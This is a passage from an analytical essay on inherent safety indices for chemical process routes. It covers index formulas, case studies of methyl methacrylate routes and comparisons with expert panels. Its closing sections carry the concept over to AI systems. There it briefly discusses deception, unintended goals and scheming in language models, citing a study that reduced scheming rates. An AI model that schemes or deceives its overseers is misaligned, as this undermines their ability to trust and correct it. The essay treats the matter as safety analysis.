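Heikkilä thought the prototype concentrated too much on reactions, since most of the equipment in a plant is usually elsewhere. Her index, published in full in 1999, adds scores for the heat that reactions give off, unintended reactions, corrosion, the type of equipment and the way the parts of the process are connected. It drops yield. The total is the sum of a chemical index and a process index:

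*Chemical index = heat of main reaction + heat of side reactions + chemical interaction + (flammability + explosiveness + toxicity) + corrosiveness*

*Process index = inventory + temperature + pressure + equipment safety + process structure*

Each term is a subindex with its own maximum, and a wider range gives it more influence on the total. Heikkilä set the ranges from a survey of experts and her own judgement. A company may change the weights but must then use the same ones for every alternative it compares.

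Nearly every subindex is based on the worst case. The temperature score comes from the hottest part of the process, or from a part below freezing if that scores higher. The pressure score comes from the point of highest pressure. For flammability, explosiveness and toxicity, the engineer adds the three scores for each substance and uses the largest sum. For inventory, the engineer instead adds up the contents of all the process vessels, assuming that material spends an hour in each.

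The prototype also applies a worst-case rule, but only to the chemicals within each step, and then adds up the steps. In Heikkilä's index, extra steps at mild temperatures and pressures don't raise the temperature and pressure scores, however many there are. They raise the total only if they increase the inventory enough to reach the next band, or are worse than the rest of the process in some other way. Removing the second most hazardous chemical from a process also earns no credit.

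Her inventory bands are also much finer than the prototype's. Up to 1 tonne scores 0, up to 10 tonnes scores 1, up to 50 scores 2 and up to 200 scores 3, and the maximum of 5 begins at 500 tonnes. The limits are about ten times higher for storage areas, where tanks stand further apart. Reducing the contents of the vessels from 150 tonnes to 5 would lower her index's score by two points but leave the prototype's unchanged.

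One of Heikkilä's case studies is a plant that makes 100,000 tonnes of acetic acid a year from methanol and carbon monoxide. She scored the reaction and distillation sections separately. The table gives the maximum equipment score for the main process area; the maximum for storage areas is 3.

| Subindex | What decides the score | Maximum | Reaction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of main reaction | Heat released per gram of reaction mixture | 4 | 1 | 0 |
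| Heat of side reactions | The same, for the worst side reaction | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Chemical interaction | Worst unintended reaction between substances present | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flammability, explosiveness and toxicity | The substance with the highest sum | 4 + 4 + 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Corrosiveness | Construction material required | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inventory | Tonnes in the process vessels | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Temperature | Worst band reached in the section | 4 | 2 | 2 |
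| Pressure | Highest in the section | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment safety | Most hazardous type of equipment | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Process structure | Design recommendations and past accidents | 5 | Left out | Left out |
| **Total** | | **50** | **29** | **19** |

The reaction section scores ten points more. Three come from the heat of the reactions and three from carbon monoxide, which is present only in that section. Higher pressure adds two, and equipment adds another two because the section needs a compressor to feed in the gas. Inventory makes no difference because Heikkilä used the whole process's inventory of 100 tonnes for both sections.

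She concludes that the distillation section is inherently safer. The scores support this, but a designer cannot build the distillation section instead of the reactor. The result is more useful for deciding which part of the plant to work on first.

Heikkilä left the process structure subindex out of both totals. It reflects how the units fit together, and she could find no rule for calculating that from physical properties, so the engineer searches a database of accidents and design recommendations for similar cases. A recommended or standard arrangement scores 0, one with no data scores 2, and one with a major accident on record scores 5.

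A search for the acetic acid process as a whole gave it a score of 2. The alternative, oxidising butane, scored 5 because pure oxygen had once entered a gas-fired boiler at such a plant, and the explosions had killed three people. This subindex uses experience that the others ignore, but it also means a new process with no history can score better than an old one with well-documented accidents.

### What later indices changed

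*Expert System for the Design of Inherently Safer Processes* (Palaniappan, Srinivasan and Tan, 2002) presents i-Safe, an index that helps compare routes whose totals are nearly equal. According to a review in *Quantitative Safety and Health Assessment Based on Fuzzy Inference and AHP* (Jiao and Xiang, 2016), i-Safe still adds penalties but also has five supplementary indices, which cover hazardous chemicals, hazardous reactions, the total for the chemicals, the worst chemical and the worst reaction. The first of the two i-Safe papers covers the choice of route, and the second extends the method to the flowsheet.

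These indices all score chemicals one at a time, although a real pipe often contains a mixture. *Process route index (PRI) to assess level of explosiveness* (Shariff and Leong, 2009) therefore scores the mixture itself. The index combines the mixture's density, pressure, heating value and flammability limits, and adjusts those limits for temperature and pressure. It covers only explosions, so it cannot compare routes on toxicity.

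Fuzzy logic addresses a different problem, the sudden jumps in score between bands. In Heikkilä's index, a process at 299 °C scores 2 for temperature and one at 301 °C scores 3, although the two are practically the same. Gentile, Rogers and Mannan's *Development of an inherent safety index based on fuzzy logic* (2003) proposed an index in which a value can belong partly to one band and partly to the next.

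Jiao and Xiang's own index, for example, uses overlapping temperature bands. Between 185 °C and 450 °C, membership of the "moderate hazard" band falls steadily from full to none, while membership of the "high hazard" band rises from none to full. A temperature of 299 °C is therefore about 57% moderate and 43% high, and 301 °C is about 56% moderate and 44% high. These percentages are degrees of membership, not probabilities of an accident. A set of rules then converts them into a score between 0 and 1. A reaction at 200 °C scores 0.3.

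The jump disappears, but somebody still has to decide where the bands begin and end. Jiao and Xiang also warn that results can become unrealistic when a fuzzy index combines scores in several stages, because the intermediate scores have no physical meaning. They therefore convert each property separately and combine the results with weights. They derive the weights by comparing the properties in pairs, based on how they rank the principles of inherent safety by importance.

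Khan and Amyotte's Integrated Inherent Safety Index (2004) uses a ratio instead of a sum:

*Integrated index = inherent safety potential index ÷ hazard index*

The numerator of the ratio scores how well the design applies principles such as minimising and substituting, and the denominator scores the damage the process could do, after allowing for the controls it needs. A higher number is therefore better, the reverse of the other indices. Because the calculation includes controls, the index does not measure the hazard alone. It can give an analyst confidence that one process is safer than another, but takes enormous effort to calculate, according to Sultana and Haugen (2021) in *Development of an inherent system safety index (ISSI)*.

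Their own index starts by imagining a system that cannot do any harm. The engineer scores how far each property of the real process departs from that state, usually from 0 to 10. A material that does not burn scores 0 for flammability, for example, and one with a flash point below 0 °C scores 10. The index is the sum of four subindices:

- Inflow covers the materials and energy that the process takes in.
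- Production covers the substances, heat, waste and emissions that it generates.
- Complexity combines 14 items, such as the number of streams, recycles and unstable intermediates.
- Vulnerability adds penalties for extreme values and for dangerous combinations, such as a toxic material at high pressure.

For each material, Sultana and Haugen average the scores for flammability, instability, corrosiveness and toxicity, then multiply the average by a score for quantity. Halving the same quantity score therefore lowers the result four times as much for a material with an average hazard of 8 as for one with an average of 2. In the prototype and in Heikkilä's index, a point of inventory counts the same for every material. Sultana and Haugen then average the results over all the materials instead of keeping only the worst, so replacing any hazardous material can improve the score.

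The vulnerability penalties deal with a problem that Lawrence recognised but left for later. An index that scores a reactor's size and pressure separately and adds the results cannot reproduce how the two combine in a leak. Lawrence repeats an example from Kletz in which a small reactor at high pressure loses all its contents, but doesn't hold much, while a large reactor at low pressure loses only a little. A medium-sized reactor at medium pressure can lose more than either.

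Sultana and Haugen applied their index to the same six routes to methyl methacrylate.

| Route | Inflow | Production | Complexity | Vulnerability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 73.38 | 93.22 | 8.33 | 132.56 | 307.48 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 60.15 | 106.00 | 6.47 | 130.25 | 302.86 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 68.42 | 112.25 | 5.27 | 104.00 | 289.93 |
| Propylene | 71.52 | 69.88 | 5.80 | 110.25 | 257.45 |
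| Isobutylene | 70.63 | 65.25 | 4.47 | 60.75 | 201.09 |
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 63.75 | 58.25 | 4.00 | 46.50 | 172.50 |

The best two routes and the worst one are the same as in Lawrence's ranking, but the methyl propionate route drops from third best to second worst, less than five points from the bottom. It has only three steps, which helped it in the prototype, but it receives nearly as many vulnerability penalties as the acetone cyanohydrin route.

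Those penalties account for 86 of the 135 points between the best and worst routes. Sultana and Haugen explain the poor result for acetone cyanohydrin by its many stages, streams and pieces of equipment, which they say make it complex and vulnerable. But the complexity subindex contributes only about four points to the gap. The ranking of the routes therefore depends heavily on which combinations the engineer penalises and by how much. Sultana and Haugen set many of those penalties from a qualitative reading of accident databases and case studies.

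They also had to leave energy use, equipment efficiency and waste out of the case study, because they did not have enough data.

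## Do the indices measure inherent safety?

Lawrence's prototype index and Sultana and Haugen's index rank the six routes to methyl methacrylate differently. No instrument measures inherent safety directly, so researchers can't check either index against a direct measurement. They have instead compared the scores with expert opinion and with one another.

### Eight experts, six routes

Lawrence asked eight safety specialists from industry and universities, including Kletz, to judge the six routes. The specialists were well informed, but five of them had ties to Loughborough University, where Lawrence was writing his thesis, so the panel was not very independent.

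The first questionnaire asked for a "gut feeling" and allowed two hours at most. The experts ranked the whole routes four times: by potential for a major accident with loss of life, for a medium-sized accident, and for an incident that alarms the neighbours, and then overall. The second questionnaire listed the individual reaction steps in random order, and the experts scored each step from 1 to 5. Lawrence then added up the step scores to rank the routes again. A few experts worked out which step belonged to which route, which somewhat weakened the design. A third questionnaire asked for criticism of the index, and five of the eight experts came to a meeting afterwards.

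The experts largely agreed with each other. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80 for the overall ranking in the first questionnaire and 0.85 in the second. The experts' combined rankings also resembled the prototype's, with a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.83 for the first questionnaire and 0.94 for the second. Shuffling six routes at random would produce a match as good as the first about 3% of the time, and one as good as the second less than 1% of the time.

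The table gives the order of the routes by each method, with 1 as the safest. It includes Lawrence's second index, which estimates deaths.

| Route | Steps | Experts, whole routes | Experts, step by step | Prototype | Lawrence's deaths index | Sultana and Haugen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
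| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Propylene | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Acetone cyanohydrin | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Lawrence concluded that the experts had validated the prototype for these six routes, but the experts were more cautious. At the meeting they said they had relevant safety experience but were not experts in assessing the inherent safety of chemical routes. Six of the eight had wanted inventory or throughput figures that they did not have. One wrote that he doubted the value of the exercise, and another that he had no confidence in the judgement of people who did not know the processes.

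### How much of the match comes from counting steps?

The number of steps in a route accounts for about 95% of the variation in the prototype's totals, and it predicts the experts' rankings about as well as the totals do. The ordinary correlation between the totals and the experts' combined ranks is 0.79 for the first questionnaire and 0.93 for the second. Using the number of steps instead of the totals gives 0.75 and 0.93, on Lawrence's figures. So for these six routes, the seven properties and their scoring tables add very little to a count of the steps, although the prototype does put the three routes that have three steps each in the same order as the experts.

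The second questionnaire was bound to rate long routes as more dangerous, because Lawrence added up the experts' step scores just as the index adds up its own. When he divided both sets of totals by the number of steps, the rank correlation between them fell from 0.94 to 0.49. The first questionnaire is somewhat better evidence, because the experts ranked whole routes and did not have to score every step. They still put the three shortest routes first. According to Lawrence, however, most of them scored the key features of each route and added up those scores, which may also have counted against the longer routes. The longer routes may also contain worse chemicals, and six routes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

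Comparing individual steps avoids the problem. Lawrence reports mostly weak correlations between the prototype's step scores and those of individual experts, but his table cannot be right. One expert gave every step the same score under all three criteria, yet the table lists three different correlations for him, two of them negative. The average of the eight experts' major-accident scores in the appendix has a correlation of about 0.66 with the prototype's scores. The prototype therefore partly reflects the hazards of a step, but it accounts for less than half of the variation in the experts' average scores.

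Lawrence thinks the dependence on the number of steps is mostly reasonable, because longer routes are more complex. One expert made a similar point about pipework, where many leaks start. Others on the panel doubted that a two-step route was necessarily twice as bad as a one-step route, and some suggested it could be three times as bad. The prototype assumes the relationship is linear.

The answer depends on what the score is for. A long route has more places where a leak can occur, so the number of steps is a reasonable rough measure of complexity and perhaps of how often something will go wrong. It is a poor guide to the worst accident, which depends on the largest or most toxic release, not on the number of mild steps. Under the narrow definition of inherent safety, which concerns the hazard itself, a designer should want to see complexity and the worst accident scored separately. Lawrence's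 cost figures also suggest that the total score reflects how much equipment a route needs. The prototype's scores account for 90% of the variation in production cost when that cost includes a 20% return on investment.

### Comparisons between indices

The methyl methacrylate routes became the standard test. *Comparison of inherent safety indices in process concept evaluation* (2004), a conference paper, used them to compare several indices with expert evaluations, and so did Rahman, Heikkilä and Hurme in 2005. Al-hamdani and Hassim (2013), in *Correlation Study of Safety, Health and Environmental Properties at Inherent Level*, summarise the 2005 results:

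| Index | Difference from experts, whole routes | Difference from experts, parts of routes |
|---|---|---|
| Heikkilä's index | 3.5% | About 10% |
| Prototype | 9% | 15% |
| i-Safe | 10% | 15% |

Heikkilä's index performs best, but the test is partly circular because she set the ranges of her subindices partly from expert opinion, apparently that of Lawrence's panel. An index tuned to what a group of experts considers important should come close to that group's rankings. The circularity is only partial, because rating the importance of pressure or toxicity in general is a different task from ranking six particular routes. Lawrence's second index has the same weakness, since he used the panel's importance ratings to set many of its scores and then compared the results with the panel's rankings.

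Hassim, Grönlund and Hurme (2008), in *Inherent EHS Considerations in Process Development*, found even closer agreement, measured by R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other set accounts for. R² was about 0.95 among the three safety indices. Against expert scores, it was 0.97 for Heikkilä's index, 0.90 for i-Safe and 0.87 for the prototype. They took the expert scores from Lawrence's thesis, and 0.87 is the square of the 0.93 he had already reported, so it adds no new evidence about the prototype.

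They also scored each part of a route separately and added up the results, even for Heikkilä's index, whose worst-case rules would otherwise give little weight to a route's length. An index of occupational health, which they included for comparison, matched the experts' safety rankings at 0.92, better than two of the three safety indices. Hassim and colleagues attribute this to the similar properties that the indices score. Adding up the parts of each route probably contributes too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because another additive index, which counts only fugitive emissions (the small leaks of normal operation), matched the experts at 0.17.

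Heikkilä's index and i-Safe agreed much less when Al-hamdani and Hassim compared three routes to benzene. Heikkilä's index gave the routes 31, 32 and 32 points and i-Safe gave them 18, 20 and 18, for an R² of 0.25, compared with 0.96 on methyl methacrylate. Al-hamdani and Hassim suggest this is partly because each benzene route has only one part, so none is longer than another. That fits the suspicion about counting steps, but three routes whose scores differ by a point or two are weak evidence. In the same study, Heikkilä's index and the health index had an R² of 1, because the health scores were 21, 22 and 22, each 10 points below Heikkilä's.

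How closely two indices agree can also depend on which hazards are compared. Al-hamdani and Hassim cite a 2001 study in which Koller and colleagues examined nine processes, eight of them batch processes. In that study, Heikkilä's index and the Dow index ranked fire, explosion and reaction hazards in nearly the same way but gave totally different results for toxic hazards.

*Comparison of safety indexes for chemical processes under uncertainty* (El-Halwagi, Jiménez-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2019) applied four indices of fire and explosion hazard to a plant that makes ethylene from shale gas. The indices use different inputs and gave different rankings. Some also responded better than others when the designers changed the operating conditions. The Dow index relies heavily on its material factor, which stays the same however the plant runs. Another index multiplies density by pressure, heating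 value and flammability, so liquids would score far above gases just because they are denser. El-Halwagi and colleagues had to score liquids and gases separately to get sensible results.

### Accident records

None of these comparisons tests an index against accidents. Some of the indices do use accident data. Heikkilä, for example, used accident statistics to score types of equipment, but this does not test whether the finished score predicts accidents. She also cites about 23,000 accidents with toxic chemicals in the United States between 1993 and 1995, and around 60 deaths, as a reason to design safer plants. These figures do not show whether plants with better scores had fewer or milder accidents.

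Such a test would be hard to do well. One of Lawrence's experts ranked the acetone cyanohydrin route as the least inherently safe, but pointed out that ICI had run it for 60 years with one death. Careful operators can run a hazardous process with few accidents, as airlines do with aircraft, so a simple count of deaths per plant would reflect the quality of the alarms, maintenance and staff as well as the hazard.

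A fairer test would use only cases where the safeguards had failed, and check whether plants with worse scores had worse releases. This would be hard to run because large releases are rare, and the investigators would have to score each plant from its original design without knowing how the accident turned out. Lawrence recommended a statistical study of a large number of incidents, but only to find out how often releases start in storage and how often they start in reactors.

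### Apples and pears

Most of Lawrence's experts objected to adding scores for unrelated things, such as temperature and pressure. He called this the "apples and pears" problem. One expert asked how much inventory equals how much toxicity, and whether it is logical to add them at all. Another said that adding scores for different kinds of hazard could not be justified.

The usual reply is that an index adds points, not degrees and atmospheres. Sultana and Haugen argue that their method removes the problem because it scores each property by its departure from a harmless state before adding the scores. This removes the units, but it leaves Lawrence's harder question of who decides that a pressure of 10 bar deserves the same score as a temperature of 300 °C. The physics of a leak or a fire does not determine how to weigh one against the other.

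Hendershot raised a related objection in 1997, that an index contains a judgement about the relative importance of different hazards. Its users may not share that judgement or even notice it. In the prototype, toxicity can contribute at most 8 points and temperature 10, so a very hot reactor can score higher than the most toxic substance. People living near the plant might well consider the toxic substance the greater hazard.

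Heikkilä replies that any total needs weights. She is right, because even adding the scores as they stand is a choice of weights. She also had a practical reason for wanting a single number. She used her index in a computer program that generates many versions of a process, keeps the best and recombines them, and the program needs one score per version to rank them. But weights are unavoidable only if someone wants a total. A company choosing between two routes can instead look at the separate scores and argue about them openly.

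Adding up scores also ignores how hazards combine. One expert on the panel thought that high pressure together with a liquid that would boil off on release was more important than either alone. Sultana and Haugen's penalties for dangerous combinations address this problem, but they add another set of weights that somebody has to choose.

### Bands, stocks and blanks

Scoring tables turn small differences into whole points. Lawrence gave both 3 and 4 points to hydrogen cyanide, whose exposure limit of 10 parts per million lies on the edge between two bands. His table puts that value in the lower-scoring band, so 3 is correct. In the questionnaire he sent to the experts, the acetone cyanohydrin route totals 108 instead of 103, with a different score for every step.

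An error of that size doesn't change which route ranks worst, since the next one scores 79. But the best three routes score 47, 49 and 52, and the error could reorder them. Routes this close are best treated as tied. Lawrence describes the results as a guide and not as hard and fast recommendations.

The treatment of inventory is a more serious fault. The prototype's first band runs up to 250 tonnes, so inventory did not affect the ranking. The seven experts who rated the importance of each property all gave inventory the top mark. Yield, which did affect the ranking, came near the bottom of their list. The experts explained that a low yield matters mainly because it increases the inventory.

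Bayer's announced reduction at Institute, from about 90 tonnes of methyl isocyanate to 18, would not have changed the prototype's score. Both amounts would have scored one point, as would the roughly 25 tonnes that escaped at Bhopal. In Heikkilä's index, using the bands for process vessels, Bayer's cut changes the score by one point.

Both indices also assume that material spends an hour in each vessel unless the designer knows the actual time. One expert objected that an old and a new method of making nitroglycerine had the same hourly output, although the old method held 1,000 times as much of the explosive. With the one-hour assumption, the two would look identical. Kletz's original argument was about this kind of difference, and an index that can't reflect it does not measure how well a design follows the principle of minimising.

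Lawrence accepted the criticism. The panel suggested that 250 tonnes should score the full 10 points for a reactor, because anything larger is probably a storage tank. He also found that real reaction times range from a few seconds to a few hours, so assuming one hour can make the inventory estimate wrong by several orders of magnitude. The scoring bands are easy to refine, but no change to the scoring table will solve the much harder problem of estimating the inventory before the vessels are designed.

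The prototype also scores some of the wrong properties. It measures explosiveness by the gap between the lowest and highest concentrations in air that can explode. Ammonia has a gap of 11 percentage points and scores 2, while pentane has a gap of 6.4 and scores 1. But pentane vapour can ignite once it reaches 1.4% in air, and ammonia only once it reaches 16%, so a pentane leak forms an explosive cloud far more easily. One of the experts pointed this out, and Lawrence dropped the measure from his second index.

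The prototype counts missing data as zero, so a poorly studied chemical looks safe. Isobutyryl fluoride, an intermediate in the propylene route, has no scores for toxicity, flammability or explosiveness. One of the experts instead assumed that this substance was flammable, and another assumed flammability wherever the data were missing. A cautious index could likewise use the worst plausible value. Alternatively, designers could calculate the total twice, with the lowest and the highest plausible values. If the ranking changes, they know which measurement to obtain first.

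### Proposed repairs

The most direct answer to the problem of apples and pears is to convert every hazard into the same physical quantity. Lawrence considered blast area, calculated from the mass of TNT that would release the same energy, but chose the number of people an accident could kill. For explosions he used a rule that Marshall, a specialist in chemical hazards, had derived largely from records of wartime bombing. With 850 people per square kilometre around the plant, it becomes:

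*Deaths = 0.85 × (tonnes of TNT equivalent)^(2/3)*

The power of two-thirds comes from geometry. The volume a blast fills grows in proportion to its energy, but people are spread over the ground, and the area the blast covers grows only as the two-thirds power of that volume.

For example, the acetone cyanohydrin route uses 3.63 tonnes of acetone an hour, and Lawrence assumed that the plant keeps 14 days' supply, about 1,220 tonnes. Burning acetone releases 6.6 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but only about 5% of that energy would go into the blast. The store is therefore equivalent to 404 tonnes of TNT, and the formula gives 46 deaths. Halving the stock would cut this to about 29, whereas the prototype would give both stocks the same score. The result is a number of deaths, which anyone can understand, and the designer can question each assumption separately.

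The results were less convincing than the method. Storage dominated them, accounting for 153 of the 180 deaths in the acetone cyanohydrin route, because Lawrence assumed that the whole contents of every tank would escape. That fits Kletz's advice about stocks, but it makes the ranking depend heavily on the guess of 14 days. For reactors and separation equipment, Lawrence rounded most results up to the next whole death, so a toxic hazard of a few thousandths of a death in one step appears in the table as 1. The totals for this equipment put the routes in exactly the same order as the experts' second questionnaire, but because so many results were rounded up, the totals are largely another count of the steps.

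Missing data also distorted the results more here than in the prototype. For toxic releases, Lawrence needed the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and he had no figure for carbon monoxide or hydrogen fluoride. The propylene route uses both, so its index leaves out its two most obvious poisons. The route ranked as the second safest of the six, although the experts had put it last in one questionnaire and second to last in the other. Physical units make the scores comparable, but they require more data, which designers lack at the concept stage.

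Fuzzy bands would solve the smaller problem of having to choose between a score of 3 and a score of 4 for a limit of 10 parts per million, but they would not change the weights, the blanks or the estimate of inventory.

El-Halwagi and colleagues address uncertainty more directly. They replaced single input values with ranges, drew values at random from those ranges and recalculated each index 10,000 times. This gives the designer a spread of possible scores instead of one number. If the spreads for two designs overlap almost completely, a difference of three points between their averages means little. The method covers only the uncertainty that someone has specified, and it doesn't correct a badly chosen weight, because all 10,000 runs use the same one.

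Another repair is to show the scores side by side instead of adding them up. Sultana and Haugen describe graphical methods, beginning with one by Gupta and Edwards in 2003, that compare the routes property by property and so never add temperature to toxicity. In the prototype's figures, the isobutylene route and the methyl propionate route have nearly equal totals, 49 and 52. But the worst step of the isobutylene route scores 17, while the first step of the methyl propionate route scores 26, because it uses carbon monoxide at 100 atmospheres. That difference matters to a designer who worries mainly about a single large accident.

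A profile leaves the decision to the designer. This is inconvenient when there are dozens of alternatives, and it doesn't work for an automatic search like Heikkilä's. For a choice among six routes, a profile seems the better tool. It also shows the trade-offs to people who would weigh them differently, such as the plant's neighbours. A company that still wants a total can print it underneath, along with the number of steps and a list of the missing data.

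### Why companies seldom use the indices

Sultana and Haugen's *Inherent safety assessment* (2020), a review of the methods and their limited use in industry, reports that companies have used the Dow and Mond indices more widely than any others to evaluate inherent safety, although the results are hard to interpret. Newer indices suit the early stage of design better, but few companies have adopted them. The review also identifies faults in the methods themselves. A score may not help engineers understand the hazards of a route, because it does not show what could cause an accident. Often it is still unclear which alternative is inherently safer. An index also tends to limit its users to choosing among existing options, when they could also improve the one they choose.

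The last of these is probably the most damaging in practice. A designer who learns that a route has 79 points does not know what to change. Heikkilä's scores for separate sections of a plant are more useful because they at least direct attention to the reactor or the distillation column. For Flixborough, by contrast, Kletz started with a specific cause, the low conversion, and could go straight to a remedy.

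Some obstacles are unrelated to the scoring. Heikkilä writes that companies design plants on tight schedules, using standards and customary engineering practice, and that the traditional approach relies heavily on added safety systems. The more elaborate indices are also slow to calculate, which is a problem. In Lawrence's second index, estimating the contents of a reactor takes one calculation, while estimating those of a distillation column takes twelve steps, and the column often holds more material.

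Companies may have a financial reason to choose inherent safety. Heikkilä cites Lutz, who observed in 1997 that companies had begun to require inherently safer alternatives once they understood that such plants cost less over their lifetime. Added safety systems need staff, maintenance, training and paperwork for as long as the plant runs. Lawrence's cost figures also suggest that inherently safer plants are cheaper, but he warns that six routes are too few to show this.

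## What corresponds to the hazard in an AI system

Kletz could identify the hazard at Flixborough as a large stock of hot, flammable cyclohexane. Anyone who calls an AI system inherently safer must name an equally specific hazard. A record of good behaviour is not enough evidence, because a system whose hazard is still present but well guarded can have the same record.

### The argument in four premises

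The case for an inherently safer AI system rests on four premises:

1. Somebody can name the hazard.
2. The hazard can be absent from the system, and not merely guarded.
3. The system stays useful without it.
4. The absence is hard to undo.

If all four hold, the system is inherently safer with respect to that hazard than a similar system that has it. The older carbaryl process at Institute meets them fairly well. The hazard was methyl isocyanate, which the process never used, and farmers could still buy the insecticide. Introducing methyl isocyanate meant changing both the chemistry and the equipment. Union Carbide made those changes in 1978, so the absence of a hazard can be hard to undo without being permanent.

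Chemical engineers seldom need to state the fourth premise because it usually holds for a physical plant, where nobody adds a storage tank overnight by accident. Software can be changed in minutes and copied at almost no cost, so an AI developer has to justify this premise separately.

A system that fails the second premise may still be very safe, but only while its add-on safeguards work. Failing the first premise is worse, because without a named hazard nobody can check whether it is absent, and calling the system "inherently safer" only expresses approval.

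### The first translations into machine learning

The version of inherent safety that first reached machine learning came from the philosophy of engineering. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) describes it as design in which hazards are excluded "rather than just enclosed or otherwise coped with". In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. For example, a bridge built for twice its expected load has a safety reserve, and a train that stops when the driver lets go of a handle fails safely.

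Both works distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they don't and may not even know what the outcomes are. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing calculation that a new ship is very unlikely to sink and that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

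Hansson makes this argument for extra safety barriers, but it supports removing hazards at least as well. A ship with no explosives on board is safe from exploding cargo even if its risk estimates are wrong. This may be the best reason to want inherent safety in AI, where reliable probability estimates are scarce. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that probabilistic risk analysis is impractical for systems built on large language models because the systems are new and complex and their attackers adapt.

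In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) applied the four categories to machine learning. His example of inherently safe design was an airship filled with something other than hydrogen. In machine learning, he saw the hazard as an accidental pattern in the training data. Suppose a hospital's model learns that patients scanned on one machine are more often seriously ill, because that machine is in the emergency department. The model will do well in tests but fail when the hospital moves the machine.

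Varshney proposed two remedies. Developers could use only models simple enough for people to read, so that somebody would notice the rule about the machine and delete it. They could also leave out any input that does not cause the outcome. He accepted that either might make the model less accurate on ordinary tests. Later that year, Varshney and Alemzadeh added in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) that explaining a complex model afterwards does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

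Leaving out the scanner's identity is inherent safety in the narrow sense, because it removes a hazard (unless some other input reveals the scanner). A readable model doesn't remove a hazard by itself, but it helps people find one, much as a glass panel in a pipe would show corrosion.

AI systems have changed a good deal since 2016, when Varshney was writing about medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. In those uses, a model makes one kind of prediction and does harm when the prediction is wrong. A general-purpose model answers questions on almost anything, writes programs and works as an agent. Some of the worst harms it could do would come from correct answers, such as accurate instructions for a weapon given to a person who intends to use it. A readable rule or a causal input doesn't help in such cases, because the answer is already correct.

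Hansson asked whether safe design must cover malevolent use. He observed that engineers are responsible for a bridge that collapses, but traditionally not for people who throw things from it onto passing ships. He treated the extent of a designer's responsibility as an open question. Misuse is now one of the main things that developers of general-purpose models have to cover in a safety claim.

Gutfraind and Bier offer a much larger toolkit than Varshney did, with more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering and medicine. Some come close to inherent safety, such as giving attackers fewer ways into a system or separating users from sensitive data. But none of the toolkit's five groups is reserved for removing hazards. The structural group includes physical separation, layered defences and contingency planning, so a developer could choose several strategies from it and leave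 every hazard in place.

### Three candidates for the hazard

The hazard in a present-day AI system could be what the model can do, what the system is connected to, or what the model tends to do.

Context makes all of these harder to name than a chemical. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, found no single concise definition of safety in the field, though the participants agreed that the harm from an action depends on its setting. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but a more serious problem in the home of somebody who needs care. This complicates the first premise but does not defeat it, because engineers still name chlorine as the hazard even though it is more dangerous in a town than in a desert.

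Most existing safety arguments for advanced models start with **what the model can do**. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviewed those arguments and found that they focus on capabilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a capability, crudely, as the ceiling on a model's performance at a general kind of task. A capability resembles toxicity in one important way, which is that it is present even when it isn't being used. A model that can teach a novice to make a poison has that potential even when nobody asks.

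The hazard has to be defined narrowly. "Knowledge of chemistry" would count against every useful model, whereas "step-by-step help with making a nerve agent, for a person without training" is specific enough to test. Even then, the upper limit of what a model can do is harder to establish than a toxic dose, because a success in testing only establishes a minimum, and a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly.

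**The system's connections** are the easiest hazards to identify, because somebody had to set them up. An agent with permission to delete a company's customer records is a hazard to those records however well it behaves, and an engineer can read the permission from the system's settings, much as Heikkilä could read an inventory from a flowsheet. People count as connections too. A chatbot without tools still reaches everyone who reads its answers, so removing its tools does not prevent it from giving advice on weapons.

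The hazard could be a tendency of the model, such as flattering its users, deceiving them or pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Such a tendency fits the dictionary sense of a hazard because it has the potential to cause harm, and Feakins and colleagues treat a wrongly specified goal as a well-established hazard. They also show that this hazard is hard to define precisely, asking whether it becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides.

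A more basic difficulty is that developers measure tendencies as frequencies. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They classify this drop as risk reduction and the remaining scheming as residual risk. That seems right, because the improvement is large but does not limit how much damage the model could do in the remaining cases.

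A fire needs fuel, air and a spark, and removing any one of them prevents it. Process engineers still treat the fuel as the hazard, because sparks have too many sources to rule out. A model's tendencies are more like the sparks than the fuel. Harmful behavior can come from training, an odd instruction or a user with bad intentions, and in the last case the model need not have any bad tendency.

Capabilities and connections are therefore the better candidates, and the choice between them depends on the accident. If a chatbot might help somebody build a weapon, the hazard is the capability. For an agent that might wipe a database, it makes more sense to treat the permission as the hazard, since almost any model that can operate a computer can delete files.

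### Applying the design principles

The principles of inherently safer design carry over unevenly. Most fit connections better than capabilities.

| Principle | Counterpart in an AI system | How closely it fits | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | A model without the dangerous skill, or an agent with no route to the dangerous action | Closely for actions, doubtfully for skills | The model may work out what nobody taught it |
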